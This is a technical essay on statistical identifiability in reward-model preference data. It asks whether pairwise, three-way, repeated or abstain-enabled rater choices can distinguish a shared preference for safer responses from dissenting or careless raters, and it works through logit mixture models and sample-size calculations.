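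The latent-class logit has a clear advantage for finding a norm because it can discover a common sign without assuming one. All three classes of drivers had a negative weight on cost, although the model did not require it. The latent-class logit is also better at representing a small, distinct group of dissenters. The random-coefficient logit is better when people differ by degrees, because a few classes can only crudely describe a smooth range of weights.

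The two models can give different estimates for the same rater. The earlier population of +2s and −2s has a mean harm weight of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts about as many raters below zero, 9% instead of 10%. But if a rater makes the less safe choice three times out of three, the chance that their harm weight is negative is about 63% under the normal distribution and 98% under the two classes. The chance is lower under the normal distribution because it includes many raters with weights just above zero, who can easily make three such choices by chance.

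Later work tries to combine these advantages. *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity*, also by Greene and Hensher, lets weights vary within each class, so a model could have one group with harm weights scattered around 2 and another around −2. In *Functional effects models*, Salvadé and Hillel (2025) predict each person's weights from characteristics such as age and income, so they can make predictions for someone who has made no choices yet. Their method learned differences between people better than traditional models did. But it gives two people with the same recorded characteristics the same weights, so it would miss any disagreement between them about harm.

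### What is a harm weight in a neural reward model?

In all these models, a person decides what the attributes are, whereas a neural reward model learns them. The part of the network that outputs the score, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the "score head", works from a list of numbers that the rest of the network computes. In a common simplified version, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses, the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the model still has weights, but none of the numbers is labelled "harm".

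This makes it unclear what a common weight would be. Suppose two raters both give harm avoidance a weight of 2, but one gives style a weight of 1 and the other gives it −1. If a network instead learns the features harm avoidance plus style and harm avoidance minus style, the first rater's weights become 1.5 and 0.5, and the second's become 0.5 and 1.5. Every utility and choice probability stays the same, but the raters no longer have any weight in common. A test for zero variance would reject a common weight on each feature, even though the raters agree about harm.

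The raters still agree on one direction of change. Making a response one unit safer without changing its style raises both features by one, which adds 2 to each rater's utility. To find that direction in a real network, a developer needs pairs of responses that differ only in harm, or a separate measure of harm such as a classifier's score. The "harm weight" is then a weight on whatever those pairs or that classifier measure. Salvadé and Hillel keep utility as a weighted sum of named attributes for a similar reason, and warn that the output of an unrestricted network usually cannot be interpreted as a utility.

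Neural versions of both models already exist. *MixDPO* (2026) adapts the random-coefficient logit to language model training, but it lets the strength of preferences vary, not the weights on separate attributes. It can represent people who hold the same view more or less firmly, which isn't enough to separate agreement about harm from disagreement about style.

*MiCRo* (2025) is closer to a latent-class logit. It gives each class its own reward function and lets the class shares depend on the prompt. It does not require the classes to treat harm the same way. A developer could split each reward into a part shared by all classes and a part specific to the class, but without a further restriction the split would be arbitrary, because adding any function to the shared part and subtracting it from every class's own part leaves all the scores unchanged. The shared part could therefore contain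 a safety norm, a taste for long answers or nothing.

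## What can one comparison per anonymous rater reveal?

The random-coefficient logit and the latent-class logit both estimate differences between raters mainly from repeated choices by the same person. With typical preference data, a cautious developer has to treat every comparison as if it came from a new, anonymous rater. Such data show only how often one response beats another. This can be enough to establish that most raters prefer safer responses. But even unlimited comparisons may not show whether choices of the less safe response come from careless raters or from people who really disagree.

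### Opposed raters

Suppose half the raters have a harm weight of 2 and the other half have a harm weight of −2. When one response is a unit safer, the first half picks it 88% of the time and the second half picks it 12% of the time, so the safer response wins 50% of comparisons. If the gap is two units, the two halves pick it 98% and 2% of the time, and it still wins 50%. Raters with weights of 20 and −20 would produce the same data, and so would raters who all click at random. Chidambaram and colleagues proved a lemma that, for any number of attributes, two equally large groups with exactly opposite weights split every pair evenly.

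They also simulated the problem with a population in which 30% of users had one personality, 30% had its exact opposite and 40% cared about other traits. Each user chose once between two phrases. The best models produced by their expectation-maximisation method predicted the two opposed groups' choices correctly 51.5% and 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Models trained with the users' true groups were correct 76% and 77% of the time. The method did much better on the third group, which had no opposite, with 65% accuracy compared with 71% when the true groups were known. It still returned a full set of models, so a developer who didn't know the true groups might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

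### Why symmetric disagreement is invisible

The lemma is a special case of a more general result. Write f(b) for the density of raters with weights b, x for the difference between two responses' attributes, and b·x for the resulting gap in utility. With Λ for the logistic curve from the logit formula, the first response wins with probability

P(x) = ∫ Λ(b·x) f(b) db.

The curve is symmetric around one half, because Λ(−z) = 1 − Λ(z). So Λ(z) − ½ is an odd function: when z changes sign, it changes sign too but keeps its size. Any distribution of weights splits into an odd part and an even part. The odd part is half the difference between the densities at b and −b:

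f⁻(b) = ½ [f(b) − f(−b)].

The even part is half the sum of the two densities. It has the same value at b as at −b, so its contributions to P(x) − ½ cancel. That leaves

P(x) = ½ + ∫ [Λ(b·x) − ½] f⁻(b) db.

Win rates therefore depend only on the odd part, so two populations with the same odd part produce the same win rates on every pair, even if their even parts differ.

The same cancellation occurs in any model, logit or not, whose two noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, because their difference is then symmetric. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, Ichimura and Thompson (1993) added a symmetric function to a distribution of weights and showed that no choice probability changed.

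### Careless raters or dissenters?

Call a rater with a negative harm weight a dissenter, and consider two populations judging pairs that differ only in harm. In population A, 80% of raters have a harm weight of 2 and the other 20% click at random. In population B, 90% have a harm weight of 2 and 10% are dissenters with a harm weight of −2. If one response is safer by x units, its win rate in population A is

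0.8 × Λ(2x) + 0.2 × ½ = 0.8 × Λ(2x) + 0.1.

In population B it is

0.9 × Λ(2x) + 0.1 × [1 − Λ(2x)] = 0.8 × Λ(2x) + 0.1.

The two are equal for every x.

| Gap in harm | Population A | Population B | Everyone has a harm weight of 1.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 68.5% | 68.5% | 67.0% |
| 1 unit | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 2 units | 88.6% | 88.6% | 94.5% |
| 3 units | 89.8% | 89.8% | 98.6% |

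As the last column shows, the win rate levels off at 90% instead of approaching 100%, so a developer with data from several different gaps can see that raters don't all share one weight. But no sample size is large enough to distinguish population A, where every attentive rater wants safer responses, from population B, where a tenth of raters want the opposite.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, reach a similar conclusion without the logit formula, by considering each pair on its own. If the safer response wins 80.5% of the time, up to 39% of raters may have had no preference and picked one because the form required it. They also show that if two populations produce the same anonymous data, any test for telling them apart must be wrong at least half of the time for one of them.

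The data do put limits on the number of dissenters. For each size of weight, the odd part determines how many more raters have it with a plus sign than with a minus sign. In both populations, this surplus is 80% of raters at a size of 2, and there is no surplus at any other size. Raters with positive weights therefore outnumber dissenters by 80 percentage points. If d is the share of dissenters and z is the share with a weight of zero, then

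d + (d + 0.8) + z = 1, so d = (0.2 − z) / 2.

Since z can be anything from 0 to 20%, dissenters make up 0% to 10% of raters, and those with positive weights 80% to 90%. Anywhere in that range, a large majority prefers the safer response when nothing else differs. Of the four possible meanings of a shared norm, the data establish a majority preference, but they do not show whether there is a common sign.

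The upper limit holds because nearly every dissenter picks the less safe response when the gap in harm is very large, so the share of dissenters can't exceed the share of those choices. Any single gap also gives a cruder limit. Dissenters pick the less safe response more than half the time, so their share is less than twice that response's win rate. At a gap of three units, this limit is 20%.

The data also set no limit on how strongly dissenters feel. Take a third population, in which 80% of raters have a harm weight of 2, 10% have 50 and 10% have −50. The last two groups cancel out, so the win rates match those in populations A and B. The standard deviation of harm weights is 0.8 in population A, 1.2 in population B and about 22 in the third. A claim that a weight is common across raters needs an upper bound on its variance, which these data can't provide.

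### What the win rates do determine

*The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Bajari, Fox and colleagues, 2009) shows which features of the distribution of weights the data can determine. Despite the title, the main theorem doesn't cover choices between two options. Its proof uses derivatives of the choice probability at the point where the options are identical. With two options, every even-order derivative of the logistic curve is zero there, so the data determine the mean weight and the other odd moments, but not the variance. Populations A and B both have a mean weight of 1.6 and an average cubed weight of 6.4.

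The mean is recoverable here, even though the earlier results show that no method can recover average utility from anonymous choices. Those results let each response have its own unrelated utility, whereas here utility is a weighted sum of attributes and some pairs are very close. Near a tie the logistic curve is almost straight, so each rater's effect on the win rate is nearly proportional to their weight, even when that weight is large. Of the earlier raters, 70% have a harm weight of −1 and 30% have a harm weight of 10. When two responses differ in harm by a tenth of a unit, the safer one wins 55.2% of the time. Dividing the excess over one half by the gap and multiplying by four gives 2.1, close to the true mean of 2.3. Smaller gaps improve the approximation but make the data less informative. At a gap of a hundredth of a unit, the developer would need about 600,000 comparisons to estimate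 the mean to within half a unit.

Anonymous data can sometimes prove that some raters have a negative harm weight. If nobody did, the safer response's win rate could only rise with the gap or stay level, but among the same raters it falls from about 58% at a gap of a quarter of a unit to 49% at one unit and 33% at three. *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model* (Gautier and Le Pennec, 2011) uses this property to find which weights have a common sign, given that at least one does. Without that assumption, a rising win rate doesn't rule out negative weights. In population B it rises all the way, even though a tenth of the raters prefer the less safe response.

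If the dissenters in population B had a harm weight of −1 instead of −2, they would no longer be exact opposites of the majority, and the developer could in principle detect them using the logit formula. The win rate would peak at 90.25% near a gap of three units, then fall back towards 90% as the gap grew. For that drop to be twice its standard error, the developer would need about 120,000 comparisons at the peak and another 120,000 at a much larger gap, so the method would be of little use to most developers.

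Even recovering the odd part requires conditions. Bajari and colleagues require that the moments of the weights don't grow too fast (Carleman's condition), that the differences between options vary continuously in some region around zero, and that people's weights are independent of the options they see. Normal distributions satisfy the first condition, as does any distribution of weights within fixed limits. Allen and Rehbeck, in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, note that a lognormal distribution isn't determined by its moments.

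The other two conditions are more of a worry for preference data. If a dataset labels responses only as safe or unsafe, the gap is always one unit, and a rate of 80.5% fits a common weight of 1.42 as well as it fits populations A and B. If raters write their own prompts, people who ask about weapons may also have unusual views about harm. The data never determine the even part, and they don't fully determine the odd part when the conditions fail.

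Bajari and colleagues suggest assuming that a person's weights on different attributes are statistically independent. The average of (style weight × harm weight²) is an odd moment, so the data determine it. Under independence, dividing it by the average style weight gives the average squared harm weight, and from that the variance. Careless raters break this assumption because all their weights are zero. If the attentive raters in population A all have a style weight of 1, the formula gives an average squared harm weight of 4, when the true value is 3.2. The true value in population B is also 4, so the assumption would make careless raters look like dissenters.

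### Are exact opposites too rare to matter?

Exactly opposite weights may be just a mathematical curiosity. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that if there are exactly two types of rater and at least five responses, the win rates determine both types' scores and the share of each type, except in a set of cases with measure zero. Two types picked at random would have zero probability of falling in that set.

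But populations A and B each have exactly two types, and both are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues call such cases pathological and suggest that one might assume them away in practice. This seems too optimistic for raters, who can be exceptions for ordinary reasons. Someone who clicks at random has a weight of exactly zero on everything. Someone who misreads the instructions and always marks the worse response has weights exactly opposite to their real ones, so the dissenters in population B might just be people who misread the instructions. The theorem also requires that there be two types, which a developer usually can't know.

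### When all raters are on one side

Each rater can be plotted as a point, with the harm weight on one axis and the style weight on the other. Anonymous choices determine the whole distribution of these points if some straight line through the origin has every point strictly on one side. With more attributes, the line becomes a plane. Ichimura and Thompson first proved this for the case where the sign of one weight is known, and the version published in 1998 extends the result to any half of the space.

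This works because the exact opposite of any rater would be on the other side of the line, where there is nobody. At every occupied point, f(−b) is therefore zero and the odd part f⁻(b) is half of f(b). Gautier and Kitamura (2012), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, use this to recover f by estimating the odd part, doubling it where it is positive and setting the rest to zero. The researcher doesn't need to know where the line is. Gautier and Le Pennec show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two raters have weights pointing in exactly opposite directions.

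To leave the distribution of the noise open, all three of these papers require differences between options that range over all possible values. A harm scale from 1 to 5 doesn't provide such differences. Bajari and colleagues need only small differences but must assume that the noise is logistic.

For a safety norm, the obvious version of the condition is that everyone has a positive harm weight, which is circular. Suppose a developer has data from population B and assumes that nobody has a negative harm weight. Only population A then fits the data, and it fits perfectly, so the developer will report 20% careless raters and no dissent. But the absence of dissent was assumed from the start. Gautier and Kitamura consider the condition reasonable in many economic applications, where the weight is often on price. There is plenty of outside evidence that people prefer to pay less, but the developer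 is still trying to find out whether everyone prefers the safer response. Ichimura and Thompson themselves called the assumption of a known sign "somewhat restrictive".

Gautier and Kitamura point out that the condition is testable. The test takes the surplus of raters at each point over raters at the opposite point and adds up the positive surpluses. If every rater is on one side of a line, the total must be 100%. In populations A and B it is 80%, so the data reject the condition in both. A total of 100% would rule out hidden opposites. If all of the surplus were also at positive harm weights, the data would support a common sign, and we would not need to assume it.

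In pairs that differ only in harm, this means the safer response wins almost every time once the gap is large enough. If the less safe response never won in 3,000 such comparisons, the developer could be 95% confident that dissenters make up no more than about 0.1% of raters. But the less safe response can also win because a rater was careless. If 2% of raters click at random, the total falls to 98%, and the data are compatible with up to 1% dissent even if there is none.

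A more promising way to avoid this circularity is to use comparisons that also vary in another attribute. Suppose everyone prefers clearer writing, with a weight of 1. In one population, 90% of raters have a harm weight of 2 and 10% have a harm weight of −2. In another, 80% have a harm weight of 2 and 20% don't care about harm. The two populations give identical win rates when clarity is equal. But when one response is both one unit safer and two units clearer, it wins 93.4% of the time in the first population and 96.2% in the second, because raters with a harm weight of −2 choose each response half the time, while indifferent raters usually pick the clearer one. The developer has to assume that nobody prefers muddled writing, but doesn't have to assume anything about harm.

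Pairs that differ only in clarity can also show whether some raters click at random on everything. If all raters have a clarity weight of 1, they pick a response that is two units clearer 88% of the time, but if a fifth of them click at random, the figure is 80%. The only dissenters who could still be mistaken for careless raters are those who want responses that are both more harmful and less clear, and there are presumably very few of them, apart from raters who have misread the instructions.

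Even then, the developer needs a lot of data. Gautier and Le Pennec tested their estimator on simulated choices in which one weight was positive for everyone and people fell into two clusters of 30% and 70%. The summed differences between the estimated and true densities averaged 92% of the density's total with 1,000 choices, and still 34% with 10,000. An error of that size could easily hide a group containing a tenth of the raters. Assuming logistic noise or a small number of types would reduce the error, but the estimate would then depend more on those assumptions.

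## Which additional data make the division recoverable?

Anonymous pairwise data cannot distinguish population A, where a fifth of raters click at random and the rest want safer responses, from population B, where a tenth of raters want less safe ones. A developer who can change how raters give feedback could ask them to choose among three responses instead of two, make several choices under the same identifier, or answer the same question twice, or could let them decline to choose. Each of these changes can separate A from B, but they rest on different assumptions and their costs differ a lot.

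### Choosing among three responses

Suppose half the raters have a harm weight of 2 and half have a harm weight of −2. They see three responses, one of which is one unit safer than the other two. In a three-way logit, the probability of choosing a response is the exponential of its utility divided by the sum of the exponentials of all three utilities. The first half of the raters pick the safer response 78.7% of the time and the second half pick it 6.3% of the time, which averages 42.5%. If everyone clicked at random, they would pick it 33.3% of the time. With only two responses, the safer one is chosen 50% of the time in both cases.

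When raters choose among three responses, opposed preferences no longer cancel out, because a tie gives each response a third of the choices. The logistic curve is symmetric around one half but not around one third, so an advantage raises a response's share by more than an equal disadvantage lowers it.

Populations A and B also come apart. If the three responses have harm avoidance of 1, 0 and −1, the shares are as follows.

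| Response | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Safest | 76.0% | 78.2% |
| Middle | 16.1% | 11.7% |
| Least safe | 7.9% | 10.1% |

The two populations differ most in how often they pick the middle response. Raters with a harm weight of 2 or −2 pick it 11.7% of the time, while random clickers pick it a third of the time. About 300 choices are enough to make the difference twice its standard error.

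Bajari and colleagues proved that with three or more options, choice data determine the whole distribution of weights, even if each person chooses only once. They published the theorem in 2012 with a second proof. The original proof recovers the distribution one moment at a time. Hold J rival responses equal and let the remaining response be safer by x. A rater with harm weight b picks it with probability

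e^(bx) / (J + e^(bx)).

With two rivals and a small x, the response's share across all raters is approximately

1/3 + (2/9) × E[b] × x + (1/27) × E[b²] × x²,

where E[b] is the average weight and E[b²] the average squared weight. Comparing the shares at x and −x isolates the squared term. The average squared weight is 3.2 in population A and 4 in population B, so this term tells them apart. Higher derivatives give the higher moments in the same way, and together the moments determine the distribution if they don't grow too fast.

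The argument works only if none of the derivatives is zero at the tie, because a moment can't be recovered if its derivative is zero. Apart from a factor that is never zero, the second, third and fourth derivatives are J − 1, J² − 4J + 1 and J³ − 11J² + 11J − 1. Each polynomial begins and ends with a coefficient of 1 or −1, so by the rational root theorem the only positive whole number that can make it zero is 1. Every moment is therefore recoverable with two or more rivals. With one rival, J is 1, the second and fourth derivatives are zero, and the even moments can't be recovered.

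Chidambaram and colleagues, who restated the theorem for language models, note that raters only have to name their favourite of the three responses, not rank them all, so the extra work is reading a third response.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Small differences between responses are enough for the theorem, but they provide very weak evidence. If the gaps were a tenth of a unit, a developer would need about five million choices on each side of the tie for the difference between A and B to reach twice its standard error. With wide gaps, hundreds of choices are enough, but the developer then relies on the logit formula being right far from a tie.

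The proof divides each derivative by a known constant, which comes from assuming that the noise is logistic and of known size. Suppose that population B's raters are less consistent when they have three responses to read, so that they choose as if their weights were 1.62 and −1.62. The middle response then gets 16.1%, the same as in population A. A developer who looked only at that response would mistake dissenters for careless raters. A more careful developer might notice a difference in the safest response, which would get 73.0% instead of A's 76.0%.

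A bigger worry for preference data is the assumption that raters' weights are independent of what they see. Chidambaram and colleagues justify it by saying developers assign prompts to raters at random, but it can easily fail when raters write their own. Suppose raters with a harm weight of 3 mostly ask harmless questions, which produce pairs one unit apart in harm, while raters with a harm weight of 1 ask riskier questions, which produce pairs two units apart. The safer response wins 95% of the first kind of pair and 88% of the second. If weights were independent of the pairs, this fall in the win rate as the gap widens would prove that some raters prefer less safe responses, but no rater in this example does. Fang and colleagues note that analyses of comparison data often make a similar assumption, and that in real networks what people compare and what they choose may be connected. One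 fix is to let raters write prompts but have them judge responses to other people's.

Three-way choices helped only moderately, even in a simulation that satisfied the independence assumption. Chidambaram and colleagues reran their test with two opposed personalities, this time giving each simulated user three phrases to choose from. Accuracy for the opposed groups rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, to 58.4% for both, still far below the accuracy of models trained on the users' true groups. Accuracy for the third group, which had no opposite, fell by about 2 points. Some of the gain might have nothing to do with the theorem, because a three-way choice carries more information than a two-way one.

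### Two choices from the same rater

In panel data, the developer knows which choices came from the same person. Suppose each rater judges two pairs, and in each pair one response is one unit safer than the other.

| The rater picks | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| The safer response twice | 67.1% | 70.0% |
| Each kind once | 26.8% | 21.0% |
| The less safe response twice | 6.1% | 9.0% |

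In both populations, the safer response still wins 80.5% of choices. But random clickers contradict themselves half the time, whereas dissenters are as consistent as everyone else. About 230 raters would be enough for the difference in the middle row to reach twice its standard error.

Two linked choices supply exactly what anonymous win rates lack, the even part of the distribution of weights. For two choices by the same rater, write x₁ and x₂ for the differences in attributes. Once the developer knows the win rate of each pair, the new information is

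∫ [Λ(b·x₁) − ½] × [Λ(b·x₂) − ½] f(b) db.

Each bracket is an odd function of b, so their product is even and the integral depends only on the even part of f. When the responses differ only in harm and are nearly tied, the integral is approximately x₁x₂E[b²]/16, which gives the average squared weight. The higher even moments follow in the same way, because every even number is the sum of two odd ones. Two choices per rater therefore determine the whole distribution if the three-way theorem's conditions on noise, attributes and independence hold and the noise in a rater's two choices is also independent.

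These conditions include pairs with more than one gap in harm. Suppose 64% of raters in a population have a harm weight of 3.7 and the other 36% click at random. None of them prefers less safe responses, yet this population produces the same three percentages as population B in the table. Pairs two units apart would separate the two populations, since the safer response would win 82.0% of the time in this one and 88.6% in B. A third choice from each rater at the original gap would also separate them, because about 7.0% of raters in B would pick the less safe response all three times, compared with 4.5% in this population.

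In return, the developer has to store an identifier for each rater and use it when fitting the model. This takes little effort for new data but is usually impossible for old data, because nobody can add identifiers that were never recorded.

### How much can one rater's choices reveal?

Learning each rater's weights takes much more data than learning the distribution of weights. Chidambaram and colleagues give the condition for recovering one rater's weights in terms of a matrix of attribute differences, with one row per pair and one column per attribute. If the matrix has full rank, meaning here that no column is a linear combination of the others, the rater's choice probabilities determine their weights.

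For example, a rater compares two responses that are equal in style and picks the one that is one unit safer 88% of the time. In another pair, the safer response is also one unit safer but one unit worse in style, and the rater picks it 73% of the time. The utility gap is the logarithm of the odds of picking the safer response, so the gaps are 2 and 1. The harm weight is therefore 2, and the style weight is 2 − 1 = 1.

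Suppose that in every pair the safer response is also one unit better in style. The harm and style columns are then identical. If the rater picks the safer response 95% of the time, the utility gap is about 3, and the two weights must add up to that gap. They could be 2 and 1, 3 and 0, or −1 and 4, and the last combination would make the rater a dissenter with a strong preference for good style. More pairs of the same kind would not separate the two weights.

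The condition also assumes that the rater's choice probabilities are known, but a single choice shows only which response the rater picked. To estimate a harm weight of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, a developer would need about 40 choices from one rater on pairs that differ by one unit of harm. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that the number of varied comparisons per rater has to grow with the number of parameters in the reward model. A reward model that scores responses on thousands of learned features would need thousands of comparisons from each rater.

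It's probably a mistake to estimate each rater's weights separately and then check whether the harm weights agree. The random-coefficient logit and the latent-class logit instead pool short sequences of choices from many raters.

### Classes that share a harm weight

If raters fall into a few classes, there are fewer unknowns to determine, but the problem is still hard. Fang and colleagues call mixtures of Bradley–Terry models "notoriously difficult to analyze". Part of the difficulty is that a small set of responses gives too few win rates. Zhang and colleagues proved that anonymous pairs nearly always determine a mixture of two types, but their proof needs at least five responses. Four responses give six win rates, one per pair, but there are seven unknowns: three scores for each type, since only differences matter, and the share of one type. With five responses, there are ten win rates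 and nine unknowns.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that if raters choose among three responses at a time, four responses in total are enough. Four responses form four triples, and each triple gives two independent shares, so there are eight equations for seven unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so they rewrote the problem as a system of polynomials and used computer algebra to check one example. They then proved that if one suitable example has a unique solution, apart from swapping the names of the types, so do nearly all cases.

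According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on larger numbers of rater types used richer data, such as full rankings or groups of comparisons known to come from the same type. One of these methods requires at least three comparisons from the same type.

Grün and Leisch (2008), in *Identifiability of finite mixtures of multinomial logit models*, analyse mixtures in which some weights are the same in every class and others vary, such as a common harm weight with differing style weights. They derive general conditions under which the data determine the mixture, and illustrate them on simulated data and on shoppers' brand choices. In *FlexMix Interface to Multinomial Logit Models*, the manual page for software that fits such models, Grün warns that repeated measurements are necessary to ensure that the data determine the mixture. This is consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues,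 which allows exceptions such as populations A and B.

If nothing else is known about the classes, each rater must answer the same question at least 2K − 1 times to separate K classes, which means three answers for two classes and five for three. The unknowns are K choice probabilities and K − 1 class shares, or 2K − 1 in total. If each rater answers T times, the data are the shares of raters who picked the safer response 0, 1, 2 and so on up to T times. These shares sum to one, so they give only T independent numbers. This is why two answers at a single gap could not separate population B from the population with 36% random clickers.

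Each rater must also judge more than one kind of pair. Suppose half of the raters have a harm weight of 2 and half have 1, while half have a style weight of 1 and half have −1. If each rater sees only harm pairs or only style pairs, the developer can find both splits but can't tell whether the raters who care more about harm tend to like or dislike the style.

A common harm weight is easier to establish than the full set of classes because it requires no matching. On pairs that differ only in harm, the developer can check whether a rater's first answer helps predict the second, without assuming a number of classes or a shape for the distribution of weights.

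### Asking twice and letting raters abstain

All of these methods require the developer to measure attributes such as harm, or at least to assume that each type of rater follows a logit. Saravanan and colleagues need neither because they treat each question separately. In their model, each rater has a stable type and, on each question, may prefer either response or have no strict preference. Raters with no strict preference who must answer choose either response with equal probability.

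Code the choice of the safer response as +1 and the other as −1. The average answer, μ, measures which way the raters lean as a group. Each type of rater also has an average answer of its own, and the variance of these averages, τ, is what Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement. If a rater answers the same question twice and the noise is independent each time, the two answers are related only through the rater's type. Their covariance is therefore τ:

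τ = average of (first answer × second answer) − μ².

When one response is a unit safer, the average answer is 0.609 in both populations. The average product of two answers by the same rater is 0.464 in population A and 0.580 in population B, so persistent disagreement is 0.093 in A and 0.209 in B. Persistent disagreement also equals twice the difference between how often two raters disagree and how often a single rater changes their answer. Two raters disagree 31.4% of the time in both populations, but a single rater changes their answer 26.8% of the time in A and 21.0% in B.

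Persistent disagreement is above zero in population A, even though nobody there prefers the less safe response. Raters who always click at random differ persistently from raters who pay attention. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent differences may come from how raters interpret the task and not from their values. Repeats by themselves therefore can't prove dissent, but they can limit it. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result about variances, the share of raters who don't lean towards the safer response is at most

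τ / (τ + μ²).

The limit is 20% in population A and 36% in population B, compared with 39% from anonymous answers to the same question. The 20% limit in A equals the share of random clickers. The limit would fall to 1% only if τ were about a hundredth of μ², so the method is better at ruling out large minorities than small ones.

The calculation also depends on raters not remembering their earlier answers. Suppose the random clickers in population A repeat their first answer from memory half the time. They then contradict themselves 25% of the time instead of 50%, and the overall rate falls from 26.8% to 21.8%, almost the same as in B. Waiting a long time between the two questions should help. The developer could also use two different pairs with the same difference in harm, but would then have to trust the measurement of harm.

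Repeats can't show how many raters have no preference, and the upper limit on that share stays at 39% in both A and B. An abstain button measures the share directly. If the random clickers in A are indifferent raters who would rather not choose, 20% of raters will press the button in A and nobody will in B. But if they are not reading, they will probably press whichever button is nearest, and the abstention rate will be a poor measure of indifference.

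An abstain button also helps because raters with no preference may not choose evenly between two responses. Suppose 20% of raters have no preference and, when forced to choose, pick the more cautious-looking response 80% of the time. That response's win rate is then 6 percentage points higher than if they had picked each response equally often. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the developer doesn't know about such a bias, forced choices no longer determine even the average preference. With an abstain button, the developer can calculate the average by subtracting the share of raters who chose one response from the share who chose the other.

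Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would distinguish two groups of raters that a single abstain button combines. Saravanan and colleagues also suggest offering the abstain button both times a rater sees a question. This would show whether the same people keep abstaining and whether they tend to favour a particular kind of response. If frequent abstainers favoured less safe responses, a developer who ignored abstentions would underestimate dissent.

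### How many answers would this take?

Saravanan and colleagues imagine a developer who has to decide what to do about disagreement on each question. If many raters abstain, the developer asks for more feedback. If few abstain but persistent disagreement is high, the developer personalises, and otherwise averages the disagreement away. They give sample sizes that are sufficient to make every decision correctly, provided that both quantities are at least a margin Γ from their cutoffs. For Q questions and a probability of error δ, each question needs

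- (32 / Γ²) × ln(6Q / δ) repeat pairs,
- (128 / Γ²) × ln(6Q / δ) single choices, and
- (2 / Γ²) × ln(6Q / δ) choices with an abstain button.

With 100 questions, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% probability of error, each question would need about 30,000 repeat pairs, 120,000 single choices and 1,900 choices with an abstain button. A repeat pair is two choices, so the whole study would need about 18 million choices.

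These numbers are sufficient but far larger than necessary. A developer could leave out the single choices, because they serve only to estimate the average answer, which can also be estimated from the repeat pairs. The proof also limits the error in the average product of two answers to a quarter of the margin. This alone multiplies the number of repeat pairs by 16, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision. The proof also assumes that the errors in different estimates always add up in the worst possible way.

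A rougher calculation treats the estimates as normally distributed and divides the 5% equally among the 200 comparisons with a cutoff. For each question, about 1,200 repeat pairs and 300 choices with an abstain button would then be enough under the same margin. That is roughly 270,000 choices for 100 questions, which is still a lot but far fewer than 18 million.

The simulations by Saravanan and colleagues also suggest that the bounds are loose. Their method reliably picked the right action with 512 single choices, at most 64 repeat pairs and at most 64 choices with an abstain button per question. At the simulated margin of 0.13, the formula requires over 9,000 repeat pairs even for a single question at 5% error. However, picking the right action on most questions is easier than getting all of them right at once, and the simulated questions were all clear cases.

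A developer can reduce the number of repeat pairs much further by pooling questions. About 500 pairs, or five per question, would be enough to estimate the average persistent disagreement across 100 questions to within 0.1, if different raters supply them. But an average can hide the questions that matter for safety. If persistent disagreement were 0.8 on five of the 100 questions and zero on the rest, the average would be only 0.04. It seems wiser to pool within narrow categories, such as requests about weapons or self-harm, and to look separately at any question where raters often contradict one another but rarely contradict themselves.

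The random-coefficient logit and the latent-class logit pool the data further, because every comparison helps to estimate the same distribution of weights. That could reduce the data needed to a few choices from each of several hundred raters, if the developer can measure harm well and the logit formula holds. But pooling cannot make up for having too few raters, because the sample may miss a small group of dissenters.

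## Can differences in values be told from differences in consistency?

Even with unlimited choices from every rater, a developer could not tell a rater who cares more from one who chooses more consistently. For example, a rater with a harm weight of 2 and a style weight of 1 would give up two units of style for one unit of safety, and so would a rater with weights of 4 and 2. When two responses match in style and one is a unit safer, the first rater picks the safer one 88% of the time and the second picks it 98% of the time. A test would therefore reject the hypothesis that the raters share a harm weight, even though they make the same trade-off.

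Scale is how consistently a rater's choices follow their weights. In the logit formula, a rater's scale, α, multiplies all of their weights, β, so we can estimate only the product αβ from their choices. If one rater's estimated weights are twice another's, the first rater could have the same underlying weights and twice the scale, or the same scale and underlying weights twice as large. Software usually sets α to 1, but Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this still means estimating only the product.

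Raters with the same measured harm weight can also have different values. A rater with underlying weights of 4 on harm and 1 on style, and a scale of one half, has measured weights of 2 and 0.5. That measured harm weight matches the first rater's, but this rater would give up four units of style for a unit of safety, while the first would give up two.

A careful rater can still have a low scale. *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* (Hess and Train, 2017) defines differences in scale as differences in how much people respond to factors outside the model, relative to factors inside it. A rater who carefully checks every factual claim will therefore look erratic in a model that measures only harm and style.

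### Why signs are safer than sizes

A rater's scale is positive, so it can change the size of a weight but not its sign. If every rater's measured harm weight is positive, every underlying harm weight is positive too, however much scale varies. We can therefore conclude that raters share the same sign without assuming that they have the same scale, but we need that assumption to conclude that they share the same weight.

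The exception is raters who answer nearly at random, because their preference for safer responses is hard to detect. With an underlying harm weight of 2 and a scale of 0.05, a rater picks the safer of two responses one unit of harm apart 52.5% of the time. About a third of the time, a set of 20 such comparisons would show this rater picking the less safe response more often than the safer one. The developer would need about 1,600 comparisons from this rater for the 2.5-point difference from 50% to reach twice its standard error.

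Pooling raters can make a difference in values look like a difference in consistency. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among three options with four attributes. The first group cared about all four attributes. The second ignored two of them and chose less consistently. A standard test did not reject the hypothesis that the groups had the same weights apart from scale (p = 0.9995). The pooled model gave the second group weights about a third the size of the first group's on every attribute, including the two it ignored. If one of those had been harm avoidance, a developer could have concluded that both groups' weights on it had the same sign, when half the raters didn't care about harm.

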